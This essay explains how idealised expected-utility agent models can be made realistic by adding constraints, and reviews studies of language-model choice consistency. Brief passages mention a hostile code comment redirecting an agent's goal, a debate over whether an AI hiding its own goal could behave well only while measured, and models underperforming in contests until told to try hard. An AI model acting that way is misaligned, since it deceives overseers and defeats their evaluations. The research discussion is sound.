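# Adding realistic constraints to idealised models of AI agents

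## What an idealised agent model assumes

An idealised agent is a model of an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility and needs no time or effort to think, remember or gather information. Economists have long modelled buyers and firms this way, and AI safety researchers use the same model to predict what a capable AI system would do with a given goal. A deployed agent does real tasks using a trained model, today usually a large language model, and a scaffold (the tools, memory and permissions around the model). It takes time to think, loses track of what it read earlier, and sometimes has to wait for a person to approve the next step, so predictions based on the idealised agent can be wrong. One way to improve them is to keep the idealised model and add constraints. A constraint is anything that stops the agent from reaching the ideal choice, whether a limit inside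 the agent, such as bounded computation, or a friction outside it, such as a budget or a required approval.

### Expected utility and optimal policies

Suppose a coding agent must pick one of three patches to repair a faulty program. Patch A is worth 10, patch B is worth 5 and patch C is worth 0. The idealised agent always picks patch A.

These numbers are utilities, which measure how well a result meets the agent's goal. When the result is uncertain, the agent calculates the expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. Patch B's 5 could mean that the patch is certain to do half the job, or that it has an even chance of doing all of the job or none of it, because 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The idealised agent is indifferent between the two.

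John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent's preferences fit on such a scale if they meet three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out. First, the agent can compare any two prospects, and its preferences never form a cycle. Second, for any three prospects ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Third, mixing the same further prospect, at the same odds, into both sides of a comparison never reverses it. Patch B's utility of 5 comes from the second condition, since the agent finds patch B exactly as good as a coin toss between patch A and patch C. Only the spacing of the numbers matters, so utilities of 110, 105 and 100 would describe the same agent.

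None of this restricts what the agent wants. An agent that assigned 10 to patch C and 0 to patch A would be just as rational in this sense. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise says that, for AI systems, expected utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. It describes expected utility maximisation as the standard assumption in the machine learning and AI safety literature about how rational agents choose means to their ends.

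Most tasks take many choices in a row, and the usual model for them is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s, a) for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the agent needs no record of how it got there. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. Its value is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t. The optimal policy is the policy with the highest value, leaving all constraints out of account, and that value V* satisfies the Bellman equation:

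V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all next states s′. In words, the most the agent can expect from state s is the reward of the best action now plus the discounted value of carrying on optimally from wherever that action leads.

The three patches become a Markov decision process if the agent can either submit a patch, which ends the task and gives a reward of 10, 5 or 0, or first run the tests, which gives no reward and uses one step. With γ = 0.9, testing and then submitting patch A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while submitting patch A at once is worth 10. The optimal policy therefore never runs a test. This is an odd prediction for a coding agent, and it arises because the idealised agent already knows which patch is which. An agent that could not tell them apart would expect only 5 from submitting one at random and 9 from testing first,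 so it would do better to test.

### What the model takes for granted

The missing tests come from one assumption among several. Spelled out, the idealised agent has:

- free thought: comparing three patches, or three million, takes no time and costs nothing;
- perfect memory: whatever the agent has seen stays available to it;
- knowledge of all logical consequences: the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, including what a piece of code will do when it runs;
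- a correct world model: the probabilities and rewards in its calculation are the true ones;
- error-free execution: an agent that settles on patch A submits patch A;
- no outside obstacles: no budget runs out and nobody has to sign anything off.

Logical omniscience, or knowledge of all logical consequences, is probably the least familiar assumption and the hardest to remove. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined a person who must bet money on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from the definition of π, so the theory of subjective probability leaves no room for doubt about it. The person therefore has to compute the digit, even if computing it costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox but could not prove it.

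Expected utility theory takes the expectation over the agent's own probabilities, right or wrong, so a correct world model is an extra assumption. But predicting what the agent will bring about requires some assumption about its beliefs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a delivery drone with a harmless goal that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the customer's address.

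### How a language-model agent works, and what breaks

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. When the model "thinks", it mostly writes more tokens, and each one takes time and money. The model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it does not work out every consequence of what it has read. To find out what a code patch does, it has to reason at length or run the code.

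The software usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and higher values give less likely tokens a better chance. An agent that favours patch A on most runs may therefore submit patch B on the next run of the same task, which violates the assumption of error-free execution. Setting the temperature to zero removes this variation, but the agent can still make errors because the most likely token may not name the best patch.

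The assumption of perfect memory fails because a model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes the bare model as stateless, meaning that it maps a prompt to a response and keeps nothing. Any memory across calls comes from the scaffold. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal model of this memory, in which the context holds at most C blocks of information and a separate store holds at most S. The model can use a stored block only after the scaffold loads it back into the context. Suppose that each step of a long task depends only on the result of the step before. If the scaffold passes on just that result, the total text fed to the model grows in proportion to the number of steps, n. If it replays the full history, the total grows in proportion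 to n². For 100 steps, this is roughly 100 blocks against 5,000. Handing over a whole chain of problems in a single call reduces the text further, but when Zhao and colleagues tried this on chained mathematics problems with the model GPT-6 Astra, the answers became less reliable.

The scaffold also introduces the outside obstacles. Foster separates what an agent is able to do from what it has authority to do. For example, an agent with the password to a database can delete it, but may not be authorised to. Classical planning software started with a world model in which an engineer had explicitly described states, actions and their effects, as a Markov decision process requires. A language-model agent starts without such a description and has to work out, while acting, which observations matter, what a tool will do, and whether a step is reversible.

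Another problem is not among the six listed. A language model processes both its instructions and its observations as text, so a hostile comment in the source code that recommends patch C may change the agent's goal. A Markov decision process cannot represent this change because its reward function is fixed before the agent observes anything.

### Reasons to idealise

A model with this many false assumptions is not thereby a bad model. Whether it is depends on why the assumptions are there, and the philosopher Michael Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, distinguishes the reasons. In Galilean idealisation, a scientist distorts a theory to make it solvable, and means to take the distortion out once better mathematics or bigger computers allow. The name comes from Galileo, who studied falling bodies as if the air offered no resistance. In minimalist idealisation, the scientist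 keeps only the causes that make a difference to the phenomenon and leaves the rest out for good. One explanation of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, assumes that gas molecules never collide. They do collide, but at low pressure this changes nothing that the law predicts. (Weisberg's remaining kind is the use of several incompatible models side by side, as weather forecasters do.)

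Someone who leaves out the effort of thinking for convenience should expect the model's predictions to improve when it is added back, whereas someone who leaves it out as irrelevant should expect them to stay the same. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes how philosophers have tested for irrelevance in biological models, by replacing a false assumption with a true one and checking whether the predictions change. The result can depend on the task. Ignoring the effort of thinking is harmless if the three patches are two lines each and patch C plainly deletes the program, but it is the model's main flaw if each patch runs to 40,000 lines.

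If an idealisation could be justified only by correcting it completely, no agent model would qualify, because nobody is going to turn a Markov decision process, step by step, into a full description of a language model with its scaffold. In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) argue from examples in physics that this standard is itself too idealised. They accept comparisons with theories that are only somewhat more realistic, which is a standard that work on agents can hope to meet.

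Another, more modest use of idealised models is to show that something could happen. *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice, 2013) discusses the Hawk-Dove game, in which some animals fight over food or mates until one gets hurt and others only display and then retreat. The game assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, and it describes no actual species. Biologists use it to show that natural selection acting on individuals could produce restraint in fighting, which had seemed to need another explanation. Some theorems about power-seeking AI are perhaps best read in this way, as proofs that something could happen for a simple reason. Claiming that it will happen in deployed agents requires a further argument.

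### From the best action to the best program

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the all-knowing "economic man" with a decision-maker whose information and computing power match those of real organisms. Simon noted that some of what theorists call the environment lies "within the skin" of the organism. Its top speed and its capacity to calculate limit its choices just as external obstacles do.

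In Simon's scheme, which he later called satisficing, the chooser sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that is good enough. A coding agent with an aspiration level of 4 that examines the three patches in random order is equally likely to choose patch A or patch B. On average, it examines 1.33 patches and gets 7.5, while comparing all three yields 10. The aspiration level can also rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are not. The reduction in search is greater for larger problems. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations. He found that searching for a good move, rather than the best one, cut the number to examine to fewer than 100 in the two positions he tried.

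Simon worked out the best aspiration level for a person selling a house. The lowest price the seller should accept today equals what they can expect to get by waiting and choosing well from tomorrow on. But to calculate that price, the seller needs nearly complete information about the distribution of all future offers, far more than they need to apply the price once it is set. For this reason Simon resisted including search costs in a single overall optimisation, arguing that real choosers generally do not know those costs.

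Computer scientists wanted a standard for design, and a rule of "good enough" does not say which design to build. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, got one by changing what the designer optimises. The classical definition looks for the best function f from everything the agent has perceived to an action:

f_opt = argmax over all f of V(f, E)

Here E is the set of environments and V is the expected utility that f earns in them. The trouble is that the maximum runs over all functions, including ones that no machine can compute in time. A chess program that searches every line to the end finds the right move long after its clock has run out. Russell and Subramanian therefore fix a machine M and let the maximum run over the programs l that M can run:

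l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E)

An agent that runs such a program is bounded-optimal. So bounded optimality is a property of the whole program, and individual actions may fall short of the ideal.

Suppose the coding agent has ten minutes and two ways to choose a patch. Running the full tests always identifies patch A but takes twenty minutes. Reading the code takes one minute and leads to patch A 50% of the time, patch B 40% and patch C 10%, for an expected utility of 7. If these are the only programs available, the bounded-optimal agent reads the code, even though 10% of the time it submits a worthless patch. Russell and Subramanian prove that when the deadline is known, an agent does best by using the single best procedure that finishes in time. When the deadline is uncertain, a sequence of procedures can do better, because a quick one can have an answer ready if the deadline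 comes early.

The statistician I. J. Good had suggested optimising over how long to think about each decision. But choosing the best course of thought is itself a computation that takes time, and it is often harder than the original problem. Optimising over programs avoids this regress because the designer chooses a program once, in advance. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) explains that resource-rational analysis instead includes a penalty for thinking in the utility function, which changes the goal but not the set of permitted programs.

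A bounded-optimal program can be well defined but hard to find, and nothing guarantees that training finds one. *R³-Bench* (2026), which makes language models divide one reasoning budget among several problems, gives some reason to doubt that it does. Five of six leading models could solve more than half of the problems, but only one scored above 50% on adapting its strategy sensibly to the budget. Many failures came on problems that the model had solved in isolation, which suggests poor allocation rather than lack of ability. However, the benchmark compares models with a standard that uses hindsight and that no agent could run as a program, so the gap between them overstates what a better program could gain.

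### The dispute over ideal models

Some researchers think the idealised agent is the wrong starting point, and that no set of added constraints will turn it into a useful picture of a real one. *Against strong bayesianism*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, argues against the view that ideal Bayesian reasoning, which spreads probability over all hypotheses and updates it on all evidence, should guide how we think about lesser agents. Its central example is Blockhead, an imaginary machine consisting of an enormous lookup table. If the table held the best action for every sequence of inputs that could arrive in the next million years, Blockhead would behave exactly like a superintelligence. Yet nobody would study it to learn about advanced AI, because it does no thinking. An optimal policy in table form is the same sort of object. The theoretical agent AIXI is based on an ideal Bayesian reasoner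 called a Solomonoff inductor, and Ngo argues that this is the same sort of object too, because it runs through every possible universe. He warns that an "idealised version" of a process may be a different type of thing, and may share nothing with the process except its answers in the infinite limit.

Ngo adds that the ideal is a poor guide for people. An ideal Bayesian considers every far-fetched hypothesis and gains nothing by making predictions in advance, since it can update correctly afterwards. A person who considered every such hypothesis, or who never made predictions in advance, would reason worse. The habits that do help, such as starting from base rates, can be defended without appealing to the ideal.

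In the comments on Ngo's post, one reader compared the ideal reasoner to the Carnot engine, the theoretical heat engine of maximum efficiency. The engine's equations don't improve a car by themselves, but they give an engineer a target. The comparison works well for a single agent. No coding agent can get more than 10 from the three patches, and the gap between 10 and an agent's actual average is the most its builder could gain by improving it.

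Another argument for idealised models comes from game theory. Ideas such as costly signalling or the social dilemma (a situation in which each party does better by defecting, but all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates) seem indispensable for thinking about several agents at once, and they are hard to state precisely without a formal model of preferences and beliefs. Critics can accept that these ideas are indispensable but deny that they need to be stated so precisely. They may also suspect that researchers use Bayesian models because those are the ones they know how to solve.

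Russell and Subramanian report a result that partly supports each side. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, unbounded players who know the number of rounds have only one equilibrium strategy, which is to defect. But an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are simple machines whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, by a theorem that Abraham Neyman put forward in 1985 and Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1994. Stating the theorem requires a formal model, but the unbounded version of that model misses the cooperative equilibrium. The bound leaves the players better off, which never happens to a lone agent choosing among patches. The Carnot comparison therefore fails once several agents interact, because the ideal no longer sets an upper limit on how well they can do.

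Much applied work now takes a position between the two camps. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which tests whether the beliefs that language models report fit their actions, treats exact maximisation as too strict. It allows for a wider class of near-rational agents, including those that maximise utility plus a random disturbance. The idealised agent is the special case with no disturbance. If such a near-rational agent chose among the three patches many times, it would pick patch A most often, then B, then C. An observer can use those frequencies to estimate how far the agent is from the ideal.

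## Measuring where deployed agents depart from the ideal

A coding agent that submits patch B on three runs out of ten falls short of the ideal, but this figure alone does not show which constraint to add to the model. The agent may choose partly at random, favour whichever patch comes first in the list, or misunderstand one kind of bug and get every such task wrong. Running the agent five times and taking the most common answer would help in the first case but probably not in the others. To separate such causes, researchers check whether an agent's choices obey the axioms of expected utility theory and split its errors into a consistent part and an inconsistent part.

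### Testing the axioms of choice

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve language models on investment decisions. Seven have public weights (versions of Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, Mistral's Ministral and Alibaba's Qwen), and five are proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each question described two portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and the model had to answer "A" or "B" without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster could read the internal scores that determine the probability of each answer in the public models, but for the proprietary ones they mostly had to estimate these probabilities by repeating each question many times and counting the answers.

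Language models often favour an option because of its place in the list, so every question also appeared with the two portfolios swapped. Suppose that the score for A exceeds the score for B by 3 in the original order and by 1 after the swap. Half the difference between these numbers, 1, measures the preference for the portfolio itself. The other 2 is a bonus for the label A. Buchanan and Foster removed this bonus before running most of their six tests, each of which gives a score from 0 to 1:

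| Test | What a perfect score requires | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model always answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal probability | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and less risk gets the higher probability | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | A model that prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c | 0.857 | 1.000 |
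| Continuity | As a portfolio improves step by step from worse than a fixed one to better, the model passes through indifference | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 | 0.920 |

The reflexivity score is 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)), so a model that answers A 90% of the time when both portfolios are the same scores 0.2. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. The independence score is 2 / (1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in the log odds between the two original portfolios. If adding a bad third portfolio changes those odds from 1:1 to 3:1, the score is 0.5.

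Eleven of the twelve models scored above 0.95 on transitivity, so preference cycles were rare, but these scores are for the corrected preferences. A deployed agent usually sees a list once, in one order. In the example above, it would lean towards A both times because the bonus of 2 outweighs the preference of 1. Buchanan and Foster point out that the bonus does no harm when the portfolios are identical and shows up only when the model is close to indifferent. How much it matters depends on how often the options are close and who orders the list.

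The independence scores also need careful interpretation, because a model that barely distinguishes between options can score well by having little preference to disturb. Gemma 4 had the lowest score, 0.122, and the smaller of the two Llama 3.1 models had the highest, which makes Gemma look far less stable. But Gemma is also much more sensitive to differences between options. One extra percentage point of return moves its internal score by 1.48, against 0.039 for Llama. Dividing each model's average shift by this sensitivity gives roughly 1.8 percentage points of return for Gemma and 4.1 for Llama, which reverses their order.

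All twelve models were also risk-averse. Buchanan and Foster fitted a utility of V = μ − βR, where μ is the expected return, R is the squared return plus the squared standard deviation, and β measures the dislike of risk. With the β of 0.0031 estimated for Qwen3 8B, a risky portfolio with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30% is worth 8.8, and a safe one with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% is worth 4.6. With Ministral's β of 0.0114, the risky portfolio is worth 0.1 and the safe one 3.6. Qwen would therefore choose the risky portfolio and Ministral the safe one. It would be a mistake to model this difference as a constraint, because expected utility theory permits any attitude to risk, so neither model departs from the ideal. Someone who delegates investments may still want a different β, and Buchanan and Foster showed on one Llama model that further training can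 produce it.

These answers come from models that do not reason first, some of them from 2024, so they are weak evidence about an agent that deliberates for an hour.

### Borrowing a theory of human choice

People are also sensitive to irrelevant context, and psychologists and economists have theories of why. A modeller might hope to take one of these theories over ready-made. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested this idea on twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the theory they used, a buyer first sorts a purchase into a familiar category, such as a treat or an errand, and the category then shifts attention between quality and price. The value of product j is

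u_j = α_Q · q_j − α_P · p_j

where q_j is its quality, p_j is its price, and the two α's are attention weights. In a farm shop, jam seems like a luxury, so α_Q rises relative to α_P and the buyer takes the expensive jar.

Sun and colleagues gave the models 140,000 choices between a standard and a premium product, most of them after a short cue that suggested either a treat or a practical purchase. Every model chose the premium product more often after a treat cue, on average more than twice as often. The theory predicts that a treat cue shifts attention, so that a buyer becomes less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. To test this, the researchers varied prices and qualities slightly and measured the response in the ten models whose internal scores they could read. Both changes occurred in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue, barely more than the 25% expected if each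 sensitivity rose or fell at random. So the theory predicts which product the models choose but largely fails to predict how they weigh price and quality.

Some of this sensitivity may be appropriate. A user who mentions wanting a treat has given a reason to recommend the better jam, and an idealised assistant would use it. The payment cue is a cleaner test. It specifies whether the buyer pays from a gift card or a bank account, and the buyer keeps whatever is left over in either case, so there is little reason for it to change the choice. It still raised the rate of premium choices by 36%, the smallest effect of the five types of cue.

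Neither larger models nor written-out reasoning reliably reduced the effects of context, and reasoning sometimes increased them. This suggests that too little reasoning was not the only cause of the models' sensitivity to context.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Where a task has a known right answer, a different measurement becomes possible. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran the same model on the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

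Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is what they call error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = (sum of variance over all questions) / (sum of error over all questions)

A value of 0 means that the model makes the same mistake every time. A value of 1 means that its mistakes have no consistent direction. Three coding agents show how the measure behaves, if the right result is patch A's utility of 10 and the error is the average squared distance from it:

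| Agent's behaviour | Average utility | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always submits patch B | 5 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Submits patch A or patch C with equal probability | 5 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Submits patch A 90% of the time and patch C 10% | 9 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.9 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's attitude to risks such as being shut down. A software repair counted as correct if the program passed every unit test. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula that compares probabilities, though other versions gave similar results. They also trained small models to imitate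 an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

Hägele and colleagues' most consistent finding was that variance made up more of the error on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Question difficulty could explain this, since models reason longer on harder questions. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the runs on each question at their median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their error-incoherence was much higher.

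This comparison removes differences between questions, but it does not show that length causes scatter. Whichever model is reasoning, a short argument may be able to reach only one or two plausible answers to a question, while a long one may reach several. Early uncertainty in a run may also make it longer and more erratic. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget in the models' settings, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, whereas it should have risen if length itself caused the scatter.

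The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In the models that imitated an optimiser, bias fell faster than variance as size increased. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM objects that the study's abstract emphasises the settings where incoherence rose, although it fell or stayed the same in most of the experiments on size. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, replied that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that size at least does not reliably make errors more consistent. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship inconsistent, which fits the evidence better than a steady rise or fall.

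RobertM also objects to the measure itself. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost perfectly incoherent, although it hardly ever errs. The agent that submits patch A 90% of the time is a milder example, with the lowest error in the table and the highest incoherence. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer, meanwhile, counts as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model, and explained that the measure describes what errors look like, while other measures cover how often they occur. He argued that developers already work hard to reduce total error, but make no comparable effort to control how it divides between bias and variance. He also argued that a powerful model with high variance and low bias would be good news, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ from one run to the next.

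That last argument depends on what the tests can detect. Sohl-Dickstein expects an AI that secretly pursues its own goal to show up as bias, since it would steer towards the same unwanted result each time. RobertM thinks that such an AI could behave well for as long as anyone was measuring it. The experiments don't show who is right, because they need tasks with a known right answer, and there is none for a hidden goal. Separately, a commenter on the post pointed out that the best strategy in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, is to randomise, so a formula that assumes one right answer would treat good play as noise.

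The bias-variance decomposition is still useful for choosing a constraint, as long as total error is reported alongside the share due to variance. Averaging repeated answers provides a simple check. When Hägele and colleagues averaged E answers from o4-mini to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias did not change. If most of an agent's error remains after averaging, adding noise to the idealised agent will not explain it. Bias is harder to interpret because it can come from a wrong goal or a lack of skill. RobertM makes this point about the small models in the optimiser experiment, which missed the target because they could not follow the steps.

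### Does the gap close as agents improve?

Some theorists expect departures from the ideal to disappear as AI systems become more capable. An agent that prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot will pay a penny for each exchange. If it starts with an apple, after three exchanges it has an apple again and three fewer pennies. A trader can repeat this "money pump" until the agent has nothing left. Developers have good reason to remove such weaknesses, so these theorists conclude that a very capable AI would obey all the axioms and therefore act as if it maximised expected utility.

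In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales disputes each step. He first notes that not every axiom is supported by a money pump. Nobody has found one for continuity, the condition that some gamble between the best and worst prospects is as good as the middle one. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid even a tiny chance of disaster, which is strange but doesn't guarantee a loss.

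Bales also doubts that developers would remove every violation that traders could exploit. To exploit one, a trader has to know the agent's preferences and own something it wants, and a fraudster can cheat even an agent with no violations. The effort of removing violations could go into improving other skills, and exact maximisation over a detailed picture of the world is computationally intractable. Company boards that decide by majority vote can also have circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, their board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies keep using majority votes despite ruthless competition.

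Finally, even if an agent obeyed the axioms perfectly, we could predict very little about its behaviour from that alone. The fruit trader's behaviour becomes consistent if we count a banana at noon and a banana at one o'clock as different outcomes with different utilities. Any behaviour can maximise some utility function, so we also need assumptions about what the agent wants to predict what it will do.

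Bales keeps the weaker claim that the pressure to avoid exploitation pushes agents closer to the ideal, especially in common situations where exploitation is a serious risk. If so, agents would come closer to the ideal in some situations than in others. Buchanan and Foster's results partly fit this, since cycles were rare. But most of the models they tested still favoured the first item in a list, and a seller can profit from that just by being listed first, without a series of trades.

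The main evidence that the gap does close comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a model in which the utility of an outcome x varies around a mean μ_x with variance σ_x²:

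P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If patches A and B have means of 10 and 5, and each has a variance of 12.5, the agent prefers A with probability Φ(1), or about 84%.

The fit improved as the models grew. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25%. Larger models also gave gambles utilities closer to the expected utility of their outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Rationality Check!* that larger models were more rational overall on a broad set of questionnaires and games.

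Critics have asked whether this consistency holds beyond the original questions. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the outcomes and wrote a ladder of seven versions of each, from worst to best. One ladder runs from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of a person's life. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. An agent with coherent values should choose each version over the alternatives at least as often as it chooses the version below.

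According to MINT's own summary, *Incoherent Values?*, the models picked the better of two versions on the same ladder 97.3% of the time. But when each version was compared with a fixed alternative, the models' chance of choosing it never fell with a step up on only 59.5% of ladders. For example, when the alternative was saving one alligator, GLM-4.5 Hybrid became less likely to choose human happiness at two of the six steps up. Because a single dip of any size counts as a failure, 59.5% probably understates the models' consistency.

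Model size did not explain the differences. In the GPT-5.4 family, the mid-sized model did better than the largest, both with reasoning (74.3% against 58.6%) and without it (54.1% against 41.3%). Reasoning helped at every size, raising the smallest model's result from 25.3% to 58.2%. But it did not reliably help in the shopping experiments, so the two kinds of inconsistency may need different constraints.

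Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested instead whether such preferences affect what a model does. They measured the preferences of seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then entered the models in imaginary writing competitions. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low, such as saving 60 giant pandas. Judges who did not know the prize preferred the texts written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models to try as hard as possible produced the better text 76.8% of the time.

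An idealised agent could also ignore the size of the prize, because if effort is free and it wants the prize at all, it writes the best essay it can. But the effect of the instruction shows that the models had not been doing their best, and a better prize did not make them try harder. One reply to the companion post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* was that the models may have recognised the competition as fake. The researcher answered that harmful prizes, described in the same way, did make the models write worse. That answer is reasonable, but a model trained to avoid harm might react to harmful text whether or not it believed the story.

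So the fall in preference cycles does not mean that larger models are closer to the ideal in every respect. Each symptom has to be measured separately to find out whether a more capable agent needs fewer constraints.

### From symptom to constraint

A symptom narrows down the possible constraints but rarely identifies a single one. Suppose the coding agent submits a patch after running only half the tests. It may have run out of budget, which is a friction, or it may act as if further testing were not worth the effort, which is a limit. Raising the budget should help in the first case, and asking for more effort should help in the second. If a researcher changes both at once and the agent improves, the result doesn't show which constraint was responsible.

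Forgetting is just as easy to confuse with a general decline in performance on longer tasks. An agent that fails late in a long task may have forgotten an instruction from the beginning, or it may have had more chances to make a mistake. Researchers can tell which by repeating the instruction shortly before the agent needs it, because a reminder corrects forgetting but does little to prevent other mistakes.

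The table below leaves out mistakes that the agent makes on every run. Such a mistake may come from a false belief or a missing skill, which are constraints, but it may also come from a goal that differs from the designer's. An idealised agent could have such a goal too, so the goal is not a constraint.

| Symptom | Check | Candidate constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Random scatter | Run the same task many times and average the answers. The error should shrink. | Noisy choice, in which better options are more likely but not certain |
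| Sensitivity to presentation | Change the order or wording, or add an option that is plainly worse. | Noisy choice with a built-in lean towards some options, or an information cost (a price on how far choices depend on what the agent has learned) |
| Decline with task length | Compare success on short and long tasks made of similar steps. | A hazard rate (the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far) |
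| Stopping early | Raise the budget and ask for more effort, one at a time. | A cost of thinking if the request helps, or a budget if the larger allowance helps |
| Forgetting | Repeat the lost information just before the agent needs it. | Limited memory |

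## Charging the agent for thinking

A coding agent that submits a patch after running half the tests may be acting as if further testing were not worth the effort. The idealised agent never does this, because its model includes no penalty for thinking. The natural fix is to add a penalty for each step of thought and let the agent decide how many steps to take. For language models, thinking costs money. Providers sell thinking effort as a setting (*Exstill*, 2026), and OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* estimates that, compared with minimal effort, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run at low effort and more than 100 times as much at medium effort in one version of a choice experiment.

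### The value of a computation

In the early 1990s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if the agent performs the computation and then continues optimally, minus a penalty for all the thinking involved. *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets out the resulting rule, which is that the agent should keep thinking while some computation has a positive value and act as soon as none does.

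Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, write this choice as a Markov decision process. Its states are states of knowledge. In each state b, the agent can stop and take the option that looks best, or think once more at a cost of c:

V(b) = max{ max over i of μ_i(b), E[V(b′)] − c }

Here b is what the agent knows now, b′ is what it will know after one more computation, and μ_i(b) is the expected utility of option i given b. The value of that computation is the second entry minus the first. If the agent can choose among several computations, the second entry refers to the best of them.

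### Three patches at a cost of 3 per inspection

Suppose the coding agent knows that one patch is worth 10, one 5 and one 0, but not which is which. Inspecting a patch reveals its value and reduces the agent's payoff by 3. If the agent submits a patch at random, its expected payoff is 5.

One inspection has three equally likely results. If the agent sees the 10, it submits that patch. If it sees the 5, it expects 5 from any patch unless it inspects another, because the other two also average 5. If it sees the 0, it submits one of the others and expects 7.5. The average of 10, 5 and 7.5 is 7.5, which is 2.5 more than the agent expects from submitting at random. Since 3 is deducted for the inspection, an agent that looks only one step ahead submits a patch at random without inspecting any.

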